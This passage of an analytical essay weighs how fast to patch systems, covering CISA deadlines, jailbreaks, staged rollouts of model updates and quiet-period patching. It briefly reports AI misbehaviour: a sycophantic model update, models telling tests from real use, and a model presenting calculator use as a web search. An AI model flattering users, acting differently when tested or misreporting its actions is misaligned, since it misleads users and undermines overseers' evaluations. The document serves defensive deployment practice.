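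These percentages don't show how often staff would have to set aside all other work. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today.

Events in October 2026 supported his forecast about frequency. On 13 October CISA gave agencies three days to fix one of the Ivanti flaws. The next day it gave them until Saturday 17 October to fix four more, in products from Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Ahsay (Help Net Security, *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products*, 2026). The two PHP flaws followed on 26 October. On Friday 30 October CISA listed another Ivanti flaw, with the fix due on Monday. That makes eight flaws on four dates in 18 days, although few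 agencies are likely to use all the affected products. CISA set these deadlines before 7 December 2026, when the 180 days that agencies have to adopt the new timelines end.

Butera responds to the doubts by saying that CISA discussed the timelines with several agencies beforehand. He told Federal News Network that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because three days is fast but still achievable. His claim that three days is achievable is also a forecast, and past performance is not encouraging. CISA's own officials cite a finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025.

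Lawyers at Wiley Rein call the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). They worry that companies will treat a rule for federal agencies as a standard for everyone. They point out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws with no patch. The Ivanti attack involved both, since attackers were already combining three flaws in early October, and one still had no patch when CISA listed the first on 13 October.

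Another weakness was that CISA set different deadlines for two Ivanti flaws that attackers had used together. It listed both on 30 October, with deadlines of 2 November for one and 13 November for the other, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026). An agency that followed the dates exactly could have left part of the attack route open for 11 more days, though it could have avoided this by installing all of Ivanti's fixes at once.

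A short deadline also leaves less time to check that the patch works, but three days is long enough to try it on a few machines before installing it everywhere. This is harder for an organisation with few staff on call, especially if the deadline spans a weekend. Agencies must install the vendor's patch by default and contact CISA if doing so would cause severe difficulty.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls organisations with old software and thin security teams "trailing-edge". Many of them could get away with slow patching because they weren't worth an attacker's effort. The paper argues that AI will reduce that effort enough to make them targets, and that matching today's best defenders won't be enough because exploits will also arrive sooner. If so, the organisations that most need to patch faster are the least able to, and a deadline alone won't give them newer software or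 more engineers.

Other countries have set deadlines too. CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, sets deadlines of 12 hours, one day and five days. The shortest is a sixth of CISA's shortest. The UK's Cyber Essentials certification scheme gives organisations 14 days to install updates for critical and high-risk flaws. An operator with servers in several countries may therefore have different deadlines for the same patch.

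### Applying the criteria to AI systems

The criteria work best for flaws in the software that runs a model. In the earlier hypothetical case, the maintainers of an inference engine released a patch on 24 March, and the first attack came on 27 March. Suppose the flaw gives total control, attackers can automate the attack, and CISA's table applies to everyone. If outsiders can reach the engine, operators who learn of the flaw on 24 March must patch it by 27 March. The hosting provider, which finished on 25 March, meets the deadline. The cloud reseller, which finished on 2 April, misses it by six days.

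It is safer to count an inference engine as exposed whenever an outsider's input can reach the faulty code. In many AI services, outsiders type into a chat window and an application passes their text to the engine. Engineers might disagree about whether such an engine is exposed, because it accepts connections only from the company's own application but processes text from anyone. If the company treats it as unexposed, the deadline moves to 23 May, eight weeks after the first attack. A KEV listing on 30 March would bring the deadline forward to 2 April, but attackers would already have been using the flaw for three days when it was listed.

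The test for total control can also underrate a serious loss. Suppose a flaw lets an attacker copy only a model's weights, which may be the most valuable thing on the server. This counts as partial control because the attacker neither controls the software nor has all the information on the system. If the system is exposed, the flaw is unlisted and attackers can't automate the attack, the operator has 60 days to fix it.

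Companies that sell hosted models to the US government may have to move faster. The directive covers cloud services, which FedRAMP approves for federal use. FedRAMP requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless the provider has evidence otherwise. Under that assumption, the deadline for the flaw that exposes the weights falls from 60 days to 14.

Jailbreaks fit the criteria much less well. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak for a public chatbot on a forum. The chatbot is clearly exposed, but the KEV catalog identifies flaws by CVE number, and a jailbreak that exploits a model's behaviour won't normally have one. The answer to the KEV question would therefore be no, even if thousands of people were using the jailbreak every day.

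It is hard to judge whether a jailbreak can be automated, because a model's replies vary. A jailbreak that works once in 20 attempts is unreliable, but a program can try it repeatedly. The attacker's control is probably partial, since a jailbreak affects what the model writes but not the server it runs on. The table therefore sets a deadline of 14 days if the operator considers the jailbreak automatable and 60 days if it doesn't.

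Neither deadline depends on what the jailbreak is for, so one that makes a chatbot swear is in the same tier as one that makes it help with a weapon. CISA's criteria measure an attacker's control over a machine, but most of the harm from a jailbreak may happen to people who have nothing to do with the machine. An operator would do better to ask how serious the harm could be, including harm done through connected tools such as email. Instead of checking KEV, it could search its own logs for signs that people are using the jailbreak. That search would also serve as the compromise check, because it would show who had obtained dangerous help before the fix.

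The operator must also decide what counts as fixed, because a retrained safety filter might stop the posted jailbreak but miss a reworded one. A three-day deadline for fixing a jailbreak needs a measurable target, such as blocking 95% of the variations in a test set without refusing many more innocent requests.

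## The case for testing first and releasing in stages

A retrained filter that stops a jailbreak may also turn away people with innocent medical questions. If the operator releases it to everyone at once, all users get the fault, and nobody is left on the old version to compare results with. Attackers usually need time to find and break into each target, but a bad update can break all of a provider's copies of a model within minutes because the copies are identical.

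Advocates of staged release add that testing before release cannot rule out such a fault in a model. People can type anything into a chat window, and changes that are harmless alone can do damage together. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model update that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company suspects that together they made the model sycophantic, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

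Models can also often tell a test from real use, and when they can, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real conversations. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional test, and wrongly labelled only 5.4% of the real conversations as tests.

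In the earlier cost calculation, a provider learned nothing about its own new model by waiting, because nobody else was using it. With a staged rollout, the provider can learn from a few users who get the update first. Those users take a risk on everyone else's behalf, as people who install a patch early do. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, so that their first users would be volunteers.

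### From offline tests to full release

Staged release begins with offline evaluation. Engineers run the new version on stored questions, grade its answers and compare them with those of the live version. This is quick and puts no user at risk, but the questions are often much harder than those users ordinarily ask. On OpenAI's test of difficult mental-health conversations, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 92% of the time, up from 27%, so failures fell by 89%. OpenAI estimated that failures fell by 65% in live traffic, so the test overstated the improvement.

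In shadow running, the operator copies live requests to the new version and records its answers, while users see only the old version's. According to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), hospitals can do the same with a model that assists staff, who at first record its output without acting on it. Shadow running needs extra hardware, and it can't show how a conversation would have continued, because no user replies to the hidden answer.

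OpenAI now uses stored conversations to test new models before release. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used automated graders to count 20 kinds of bad behaviour. They used the results to forecast how often each kind would occur after release, and the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

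Some forecasts were far off. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live software, which engineers can reduce. Across all 20 behaviours, however, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. Replay is useful for catching bad updates, but an operator still needs to monitor how the model behaves with real users.

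Testing agents takes more care, because an agent in a shadow test could delete real files or send real emails. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the agent's tools. They gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code and records of past tool replies. A judge model, asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. When the simulator didn't have those materials, the judge chose the simulated transcript only 11.6% of the time.

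The next step is to give the new version a small share of live traffic, which engineers call a canary release. The provider should choose that share by user, not by request. If it picks 1% of requests at random, someone who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer from the new version. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 spread this way. It affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour, but about 30% of the people using the company's programming assistant had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

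If the results remain good, the operator widens the release in steps, perhaps to 10%, then half, then everyone. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests starting with 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours.

Before a release, the operator should set a stop condition, a measured result that ends the rollout. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that someone must have explicit authority to stop the rollout. OpenAI had no stop condition for sycophancy, so it had to decide just before launch whether its testers' doubts outweighed good scores. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists possible triggers for agents, such as a jump in rule violations, an alert about leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool use.

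A rollback has to restore everything that changed together. A new model may come with a new prompt and a new search index, and the old model may work badly with either. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore treats the whole configuration as the unit to roll back. Even a complete rollback can't recall an email that an agent has sent. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* sets out a slower path for automated agents. They start by only reporting, then propose changes for people to preview, and go through a shadow evaluation if the preview isn't enough. They change live systems directly only after these steps.

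### What operators measure

Engineers watch ordinary software for crashes, error messages and slow responses. These matter for a model too, but a model can give dangerous advice quickly and without triggering an error message. Operators therefore also need to track harmful answers, wrongful refusals and how often users get their task done. They have to read these measures together, since a model that refused every request would give no harmful answers.

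Another model usually grades the conversations, because people can't read millions of them. Task success is easiest to measure with an outside check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Otherwise, the operator may have to rely on indirect signs, such as a user asking the same question again.

As Burns observed of Azure Copilot, a new model makes some answers better and others worse, so the operator has to look for a change in average quality. Several things can hide that change. Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults of August 2025 partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Users may prefer the worse model, as they did in OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic update. Experts may disagree about what counts as a bad answer. When clinicians judged ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations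 for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

Users' behaviour also changes from week to week. For the typical behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next, although OpenAI's edits to the system prompt may explain part of this. The operator should therefore compare the old and new versions over the same hours. If it used last month's figures for the old version, it could mistake the effect of a new school term for an effect of the new model. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on canary releases of models under these conditions.

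### How many requests a stage needs

Suppose the old version gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 10,000 and the new one to 2 in 10,000. The operator wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally safe, and an 80% chance of noticing if the rate has doubled. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, each version must answer about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

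requests. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With these rates, n is about 185,000. The old version would give about 19 harmful answers in that many requests and the new one about 37. With much smaller groups, chance alone could easily produce such a gap.

A service with 10 million requests a day would need about 45 hours to collect 185,000 requests in a 1% stage, and about four and a half hours in a 10% stage. Comparing the new version with all the remaining traffic, instead of a group of equal size, can cut the time at 1% roughly in half.

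The time needed to detect a fault depends heavily on its size and frequency. If wrongful refusals double from 2% to 4%, about 900 requests in each group are enough to detect it, and a 1% stage collects those in 13 minutes. If harmful answers rise by only a tenth, from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000, the operator needs 13 million requests in each group, which takes 13 days even at a 10% stage.

Testing for more faults also requires more requests. An operator that checks 20 kinds of behaviour, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect an average of one false alarm per release. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, it needs about 400,000 requests in each group, which takes nearly ten hours when the new version receives 10% of traffic.

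These figures assume that the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000. It would flag about 10.9 answers per 10,000 from the old version and 11.8 from the new one, and most of them would be harmless. The doubling in harmful answers would appear as only an 8% rise in flagged answers. To detect that rise, the operator would need 1.7 million requests in each group, which would take 17 days at 1% of traffic. Having people read the flagged answers would work better, provided they can agree on which are harmful. About 206,000 requests in each group would then be enough, with about 470 flagged answers to read in total.

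### The people still waiting for the fix

A 45-hour release stage may be acceptable for a routine improvement. If the update is a safety fix, though, users who haven't received it keep getting harmful behaviour that the provider already knows how to reduce.

A fix might halve one kind of harmful answer, from 2 to 1 in 10,000. At 10 million requests a day, full release would prevent 1,000 such answers daily. The provider worries that the fix might also double a different kind of harmful answer, from 1 to 2 in 10,000, so it keeps the fix at the first stage until the updated system has handled 185,000 requests. It also worries about an obvious fault that would spoil every answer for ten minutes before engineers stopped it.

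| Size of first stage | Time to collect 185,000 requests | Preventable harmful answers outside the stage | Extra harmful answers if the fix has the rare fault | Answers spoiled by the obvious fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 hours | 1,840 | 19 | 700 |
| 10% | 4.5 hours | 170 | 19 | 7,000 |
| 50% | 53 minutes | 19 | 19 | 35,000 |

The rare fault does the same damage in each case, because the provider needs the same number of requests to detect it whether they arrive in an hour or over two days. Keeping the stage small for longer therefore gives no extra protection against rare faults, while many more people go without the fix. A small stage protects against obvious faults, but those show up within minutes, so for an urgent fix the provider could release to 1% for ten minutes and then go straight to 10%. The whole check would still take under five hours.

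The operator can save more time by replaying 185,000 stored conversations through the fix. The replay puts no users at risk, and how long it takes depends only on the operator's spare hardware. The operator can then use the live stage to look for faults that a replay can't reveal, such as failures under heavy load.

Another option is to start with the people most at risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, which would be 5,000 of the 10 million a day. Suppose the old model handles 10% of these messages badly and the fix reduces that to 5%. If half of them go to the fixed model, the provider needs about 340 in each group to confirm the improvement, which takes a little over three hours. Everyone else's conversations stay on the old model. In 2025 OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A later change, meant to help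 ChatGPT notice danger that builds up over many messages, also began with self-harm and harm to others. In internal tests, OpenAI found no meaningful loss of quality in everyday chats. But if a fix is faulty, this approach exposes the most vulnerable users first, so the fix should pass a replay of similar conversations before release. A provider can also start with one region or language if a jailbreak is spreading mainly there.

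The first stage can also be larger if the operator can undo the fix quickly. An edit to a prompt or a filter's threshold takes minutes to reverse, so starting at 10% or even 50% may be reasonable. But OpenAI needed about a day to restore GPT-4o's old weights, and a fault in new weights would keep affecting users during that time.

Security patches need less time than changes to behaviour, because engineers can test the repair directly and the live stage mainly has to catch crashes and slow responses. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), by CISA, the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre, advises software makers to release in stages, but also to consider a different speed for urgent security fixes. The agencies warn that attackers can study a released patch to find the flaw behind it. A maker of downloadable software that sends a patch to 1% of customers may therefore alert attackers while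 the other 99% are still vulnerable, whereas a provider that patches its own servers doesn't give attackers the code to study.

### Separate paths for urgent and routine updates

An operator in the middle of an attack has little time to decide which tests to skip, so it helps to have a fast release path ready. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (2025) describes one for safety filters. Engineers can quickly release signatures, which are patterns that match known attacks, while new detection components go through long and expensive quality checks. The platform runs each new version of a filter beside the old one, which it never alters, so customers can move over gradually and switch back at once if something goes wrong.

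A fast path should include a brief first stage, since ten minutes at 1% adds little delay and catches the worst faults. Cloudflare rewrote its emergency "break glass" procedures after two global outages in late 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) also announced Snapstone, a tool for making configuration changes safer. The company wants all changes to go through automated releases that depend on measurements of the network's health. That system is also software and can fail. On 20 February 2026, a change meant to replace a risky manual step with an automated one caused another Cloudflare outage.

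### What AI developers publish about their own releases

After the faults of August 2025, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, as well as testing before each release. After problems with its programming assistant in spring 2026, it also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the assistant's system prompt, and to remove lines one at a time to see what each does. It will also gradually roll out any change that might make the assistant less capable, with a "soak period", a set time under observation. More of its staff will use the exact version customers have, instead of the one for testing new features.

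OpenAI said in May 2025 that problems such as deception or a poor personality could now block a launch even if the measurements looked good. By September 2026 it had added an earlier check, requiring GPT-6 Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's own staff could use it. The public release began with a limited set of organisations, and paying users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Part of the purpose was to keep the strongest hacking abilities away from the public, and OpenAI planned to restrict those to trusted testers even after the wider release. The wait annoyed users, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised, as TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*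 reports.

The two companies' accounts of their failed updates don't give the size of the first stage, its length or the result that would stop a rollout. OpenAI mentions "a small number of our users". If that meant 1% of the traffic on a service with 10 million requests a day, a one-day trial would collect about 100,000 requests. Comparing those with an equal number handled by the old version would not reliably reveal a doubling in harmful answers from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

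## The case for waiting for a quiet period

Some updates interrupt a service however carefully the operator stages them. A clinic that runs a language model on a single server has to stop the model to install a new graphics driver, and nobody can use it until the machine has restarted and reloaded the weights. The clinic can still choose when to do this. A ten-minute restart might cut off 40 people at three in the afternoon but only two at four in the morning.

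Supporters of quiet periods also value a fixed schedule. If staff know when the next update is due, they can take backups, test the patch and arrange for the right engineer to be on call. Users can plan around the outage too.

Waiting for a quiet period still has some benefit for a large provider that replaces its copies side by side and never stops the service. The provider in the earlier example took 45 minutes to replace 100 copies when it had spare GPUs for only ten at a time. If only 50 copies are busy at night, it has GPUs free for 60 new ones and can finish in nine minutes. It also discards the caches of fewer unfinished conversations. Edits to a system prompt or a filter's threshold don't require a restart, so there is no reason to hold them until night.

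### Windows, patch days and freezes

The simplest schedule is a nightly or weekly window. On a mailing list for university security staff, Schalip (2011) described one college's patch schedule. Staff updated desktop computers on any night between 11pm and 6am. Servers and network equipment had a longer window, from 10pm on Saturday until noon on Sunday. There were exceptions, but people had "grown accustomed to the routine".

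Many organisations patch on a monthly cycle because Microsoft, Adobe and other large vendors release their patches together on "Patch Tuesday". *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) describes the timetable at an Australian state health agency. Staff had two days to download new patches, the rest of the first week to assess them, the second week to test them, and until the end of the fourth week to install them.

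A change freeze is a period when an organisation allows almost no changes, often around a holiday. One hospital in the study had a freeze from 15 November to 3 December 2019. The team skipped its December patching and installed November's patches in the first week of December instead. Rescheduling patches away from their standard dates took 15 to 20 hours a month, which is a reason to keep to a schedule and avoid freezes.

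### What delayed patches in hospitals

The health agency had outsourced the patching of 1,500 servers to an American company. Dissanayake and colleagues studied the two organisations' meeting records from October 2016 to May 2021 and sat in on 66 meetings. Of 232 completed tasks, 132 overran the agency's own time limits. The researchers counted 417 causes of delay, since most late tasks had several.

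The need to keep services running accounted for only 6% of the causes of delay. Poor coordination accounted for 24.9%, and people supplying information late for 16.8%. Organisational delays, which include change freezes and slow management approval, accounted for 7.4%.

The 6% probably understates how much the fear of downtime mattered. Hospitals had to approve each outage and were often slow to do so because they did not want one, but the study counts that as a coordination delay. The percentages also measure how often a cause came up, not how many weeks it added.

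Restarts caused much of the trouble. Some patches needed several restarts and did not fit in the usual four-hour window, so staff had to ask for an extra window and wait for the hospital to agree. They saved time by grouping similar patches, which let them test, install and restart once for the whole group. They also updated servers in batches and used backup servers to keep services running during a restart.

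A server may be busy with other jobs when few people are using it. One server had its patch window from midnight to 3am, while it was also making a full backup, and the two jobs slowed each other down. On 10 May 2019 staff suggested moving the window to between 6am and 9am, but five weeks later they were still waiting for an answer.

### Spare servers

An organisation with spare servers needs a quiet period less, because one machine can do the work while another restarts. But each spare also gives attackers another machine to target. In *Evaluating Security and Availability of Multiple Redundancy Designs when Applying Security Patches*, Ge, Kim and Kim (2017) modelled this trade-off for a small web service with four kinds of server. A monthly patch took each server offline for between 35 minutes and an hour.

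Researchers compared a design with one server of each kind to four designs that each duplicated one of the servers. Every duplicate increased the capacity available during patching, and duplicating the server that took longest to patch increased it most. Three of the four duplicates also made a successful attack more likely, because the monthly patch fixed only critical flaws and left lesser ones open on both machines. Duplicating the name server, which directs users to the right address, added no risk because that server had no exploitable flaws left after the patch.

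These results come from a model, not from attacks on real networks. Ge and colleagues assume that the effort needed to break into one server is independent of the effort needed for another. That is doubtful for identical machines, since an attack that works on one will usually work on the others. For an AI provider that already runs 100 identical copies of a model, the main drawback of adding a spare is probably the price of the GPUs.

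### The break-even rate

An operator that is thinking of waiting can compare what it would save in disruption with what it would risk in a breach. Waiting pays only if

exploitation rate < (disruption cost now − disruption cost later) ÷ (breach loss × hours waited)

Suppose an update would cost 40,000 in disruption at a busy hour and 10,000 at a quiet one, and a breach would cost 1,000,000. Waiting saves 30,000, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a breach during the wait is below 3%. A longer wait stays under that limit only if the daily chance of a breach is lower.

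| Wait | Hours | Break-even exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until tonight | 14 | 5.1% a day |
| Weekly window, average wait | 84 | 0.86% a day |
| Weekly window, just missed | 168 | 0.43% a day |
| Monthly patch day, average wait | 360 | 0.20% a day |
| Whole of a 19-day freeze | 456 | 0.16% a day |

The rule leaves out the chance that the patch is faulty, which the general cost model includes. It also depends on the interruption being expensive. If side-by-side replacement cuts the two disruption costs to 2,000 and 500, the break-even rate for a 14-hour wait falls from 5.1% to 0.26% a day, so a provider that has paid for seamless updates has much less reason to wait for night.

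### Do AI services have quiet hours?

Many live AI systems have quiet periods. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of production traffic, found that load peaked in the afternoon and dropped sharply in the early morning, especially for a coding model. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models. Traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings, in Universal Time, and lower overnight and at weekends. This pattern lasted all year, although total volume rose and fell.

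A team that starts an update at midnight out of habit may begin well before the quietest hours. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) covers a Chinese service that passes requests on to many AI providers, and several of the paper's authors work for the company that runs the service. Requests were lowest between 6am and 8am and highest between 3pm and 4pm, with a plateau in the evening.

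Operators can forecast these cycles for a busy model. *WarmServe* (2025) describes a simple method that uses recent traffic and traffic from the same hours on previous days. It predicted the peak load in each time window with an average accuracy of 92.7%. But forecasting works less well for smaller services. *Prism* (2025) examined traffic from two companies that host many models and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. It found that the request rate at a given hour was highly unpredictable from day to day.

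Unpredictable traffic is less of a problem if there is little of it. Nixon and colleagues found that many models went for long periods without a request, and that one long gap often followed another. The operator of such a model can update it in the next gap, even at 11 in the morning, rather than wait for night.

A service with users on every continent has a less pronounced quiet period, because it is always daytime for some of them. About nine in ten requests to the Chinese service came from within China, which helps to explain its clear trough. Suppose a global provider's traffic falls only to 60% of its peak. In the earlier example, disruption at the quietest hour would cost 24,000 instead of 10,000, and the break-even rate for a 14-hour wait would drop to 2.7% a day. A provider with separate servers for each region can update each one during the local night, but the last region may wait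 almost a full day.

### Attacks at night and at weekends

Critics of quiet periods point out that attackers also favour them. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products, and much of it concerns ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment.

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on 661 cases that the security company handled in the year to October 2025. Attackers launched 88.1% of the ransomware outside the hours of 8am to 6pm, Monday to Friday, in the victim's time zone. The time outside those hours makes up 70% of the week, so attackers were about three times as likely per hour to launch ransomware then as during working hours. Knight's *Ransomware deployments largely take place when IT staffers are off the clock* gives an older figure of 76% from the security company FireEye, which makes an hour outside the working week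 only about a third riskier than one within it.

The evidence on weekends is mixed. Sophos found launches spread almost evenly over the seven days, with slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays. SecurityBrief US reports that, in a survey of 1,500 IT and security professionals in ten countries, 52% of ransomware incidents fell on weekends or holidays. That is far more than an even spread would produce, but the figure is self-reported.

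Two studies of the websites where ransomware groups name their victims seem to contradict the vendors, but they measure when groups publish, which happens after the attack, often days or weeks later. *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data* (Müller and Yannikos, 2026) covers 27,629 posts by 325 groups and reports 49% fewer on weekend days than on weekdays. Müller and Yannikos, who work at a German research institute and not for a vendor, warn that their data don't show when groups attack. *Ransomware Operators Keep Business Hours. The Data Proves It* (Paganini, 2026) describes a separate analysis of 16,699 posts, half of which appeared between 3pm and 11pm Universal Time. Paganini concludes that defenders should stop planning for an attacker at 3am, but publication times can't support that advice.

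The hour when ransomware runs is also a poor guide to when a patch would have helped, because a patch has to be in place before the attacker gets in. In about three-quarters of the incidents FireEye reviewed, at least three days passed between the first malicious activity and the ransomware. Sophos found that 37.1% of 321 attacks with a known start time began between 11pm and 3am, a sixth of the day. But stolen passwords and other failures of identity checks were the root cause of 67% of its recent cases, compared with 16% for exploited flaws. If attackers find and exploit software flaws mainly by automated scanning, the timing of those break-ins may not depend on the hour.

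Even if the night really is three times as dangerous, a short wait need not be much riskier. If a patch is ready at 2pm on a weekday and goes in at 4am, four hours of the wait fall in the working day and ten outside it. That is close to the usual mix over a week, so the risk is about the same as for 14 average hours. Holding a patch from 6pm until staff arrive at 8am raises the risk by about a quarter, because all 14 hours fall outside the working day, and the break-even rate drops from 5.1% to 4.1% a day.

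### Fewer staff and less traffic

A more practical objection is that nobody may be awake to undo a bad update at 4am. Semperis' *2025 Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025), from another security vendor, found that 78% of companies cut the staff of their security centres by at least half outside normal hours. At 6% of companies, the centre was empty on weekends or holidays. These staff watch for attacks rather than release updates, but release teams are probably smaller at night too.

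If traffic at night is a quarter of its daytime peak, a fault that lasts four times as long will affect just as many requests. If engineers could reverse a bad update in 15 minutes during the day, they would have to reverse it within an hour at night to affect fewer requests, including the time it takes to wake someone who understands the system. A planned window makes this easier, because the operator can pay the right people to be on duty. An automatic update at night with nobody watching reduces the harm by less than the drop in traffic would imply, because a fault would last longer.

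Rare faults also take longer to find when traffic is low. If a service handles 600,000 requests an hour at its peak, a stage that receives 10% of traffic takes about three hours to collect the 185,000 requests needed in the earlier example of a staged rollout. At a quarter of that traffic, it would take more than 12 hours, and the quiet period would be over by then.

People who use a service at night may also use it differently. On the Chinese service, the number of users rose again between 9pm and 11pm without a matching rise in requests, perhaps because fewer automated jobs were running. An update that works for people chatting late at night could fail when businesses send large batches of documents in the morning. The operator should therefore monitor the update through the next busy period, with staff ready to reverse it.

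### Updates that pile up

Each missed window adds work to the next one. In the healthcare study, staff sometimes had to wait weeks for the next monthly cycle to test a workaround for a failed installation. In May 2017, only 72.9% of one set of scheduled installations had finished by 11.20am, and the team had to request two more windows.

Installing many patches together makes faults harder to trace. If each patch has an 18% chance of being faulty, the rate Beattie and colleagues found, and faults are independent, a group of five has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty patch. The expected number of faulty patches is no higher than if staff had installed them one by one, but when something breaks, engineers have five patches to check. If they can only roll back the whole group, they also reopen every flaw that the sound patches closed.

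Grouping patches still makes sense when each restart is disruptive, as it was in the hospitals. Staff can reduce the problem by testing the patches separately, then installing them in one session. They should fix the most dangerous flaw first, separately from the group. The health agency aimed to install high-risk critical patches within 48 hours and left the others for the next monthly cycle.

### When waiting is sound

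Waiting is easiest to justify for a flaw that attackers are unlikely to use soon, such as one on an internal server that outsiders can't reach. At an exploitation rate of 0.01% a day, even a monthly patch day passes the break-even test in the example. If attackers are already using the flaw against exposed systems, waiting for a nightly window may be defensible, but waiting for a weekly one usually isn't. CISA's three-day deadline always leaves room for a nightly window, but a weekly window falls within it only about three times in seven.

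An effective temporary block can make it safer to wait for a quiet period. Suppose the exploitation rate is 5% a day and the block stops nine attacks in ten. The rate drops to 0.5% a day, which is low enough to justify the average wait for a weekly window, but not the full week's wait after just missing one. An operator that hasn't tested the block should assume the rate is still 5%.

The strongest reason to wait is that an interruption could endanger people. In the healthcare study, one member of the patching team said they always phoned the ambulance service before an update, even after it had approved the update, in case a restart shut the system down during an operation. If stopping such a system at a busy moment would cost 400,000 instead of 40,000, waiting could be worthwhile even with a 39% chance of a breach in the meantime. But an attack could also stop the ambulance service from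 reaching patients, and the attacker could choose when. Including that harm in the expected loss from a breach makes the acceptable risk much lower, so the wait should last only until the service can safely switch to a backup.

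## The case for blocking the attack or stopping the service until the repair is ready

While engineers write and test a repair, the operator can use an interim block, a quick measure that stops an attack without fixing the underlying flaw. For example, if attackers can reach a bug in an inference engine only by uploading an image, the operator can switch off image uploads within the hour and spend a week repairing the image-handling code. If no block is good enough, the operator can stop the service. Either measure gives engineers time to test the repair, but users lose some or all of a service they rely on.

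### Cutting the risk first

Security teams usually measure time to patch, which runs from learning of a flaw to installing the repair. Itai Goldman, co-founder of the security company Miggo, argues in an SC Media column that they should also measure time to risk reduction, which runs from when credible information about a flaw arrives to when the operator has installed the patch or confirmed that a block works. Goldman's team used an AI coding assistant to turn a patch for the website software Drupal into a working attack in 51 minutes, and few organisations can safely change a live system that fast.

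He compares two companies that each take four days to install a patch. One restricts access to the vulnerable feature within four hours, while the other leaves it open until the patch is ready. If, as in the weekly-window example, the exploitation rate is 5% a day and the restriction stops nine attacks in ten, the first company has a 2.7% chance of a breach over the four days and the second has an 18.5% chance.

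Goldman sells security software, so he has a financial interest in the idea, but the arithmetic is the same for a free block. It does assume that the block works. He advises teams to test each block against the known attack and its variations, and to check that legitimate users can still do their work. A hurried block can also cause an outage, as happened in December 2025 when Cloudflare tried to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw.

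The easiest way to block an attack is to change an existing setting so that the faulty code doesn't run. In 2015 a flaw affected almost a billion Android phones, and some still had no usable patch long afterwards. Their owners could prevent the worst attacks by turning off automatic downloads in the messaging app. Huang and colleagues looked for similar workarounds in six programs and found one for only 25.2% of flaws. The share ranged from 6.7% for Squid, which stores copies of web pages, to 54.8% for the browser Internet Explorer. Changing a setting can also disable features that work properly. To avoid a bug in one way of logging in to a web server, administrators had to turn off every way of logging in.

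Their system, Talos, creates narrower blocks automatically. Most programs already contain code that handles errors, such as a file that won't open. Talos finds this code and makes the program run it instead of the flawed function. A developer only has to know which function that is, and a crash report usually shows it. To write a full patch, the developer would have to understand exactly what triggers the flaw and keep everything else working.

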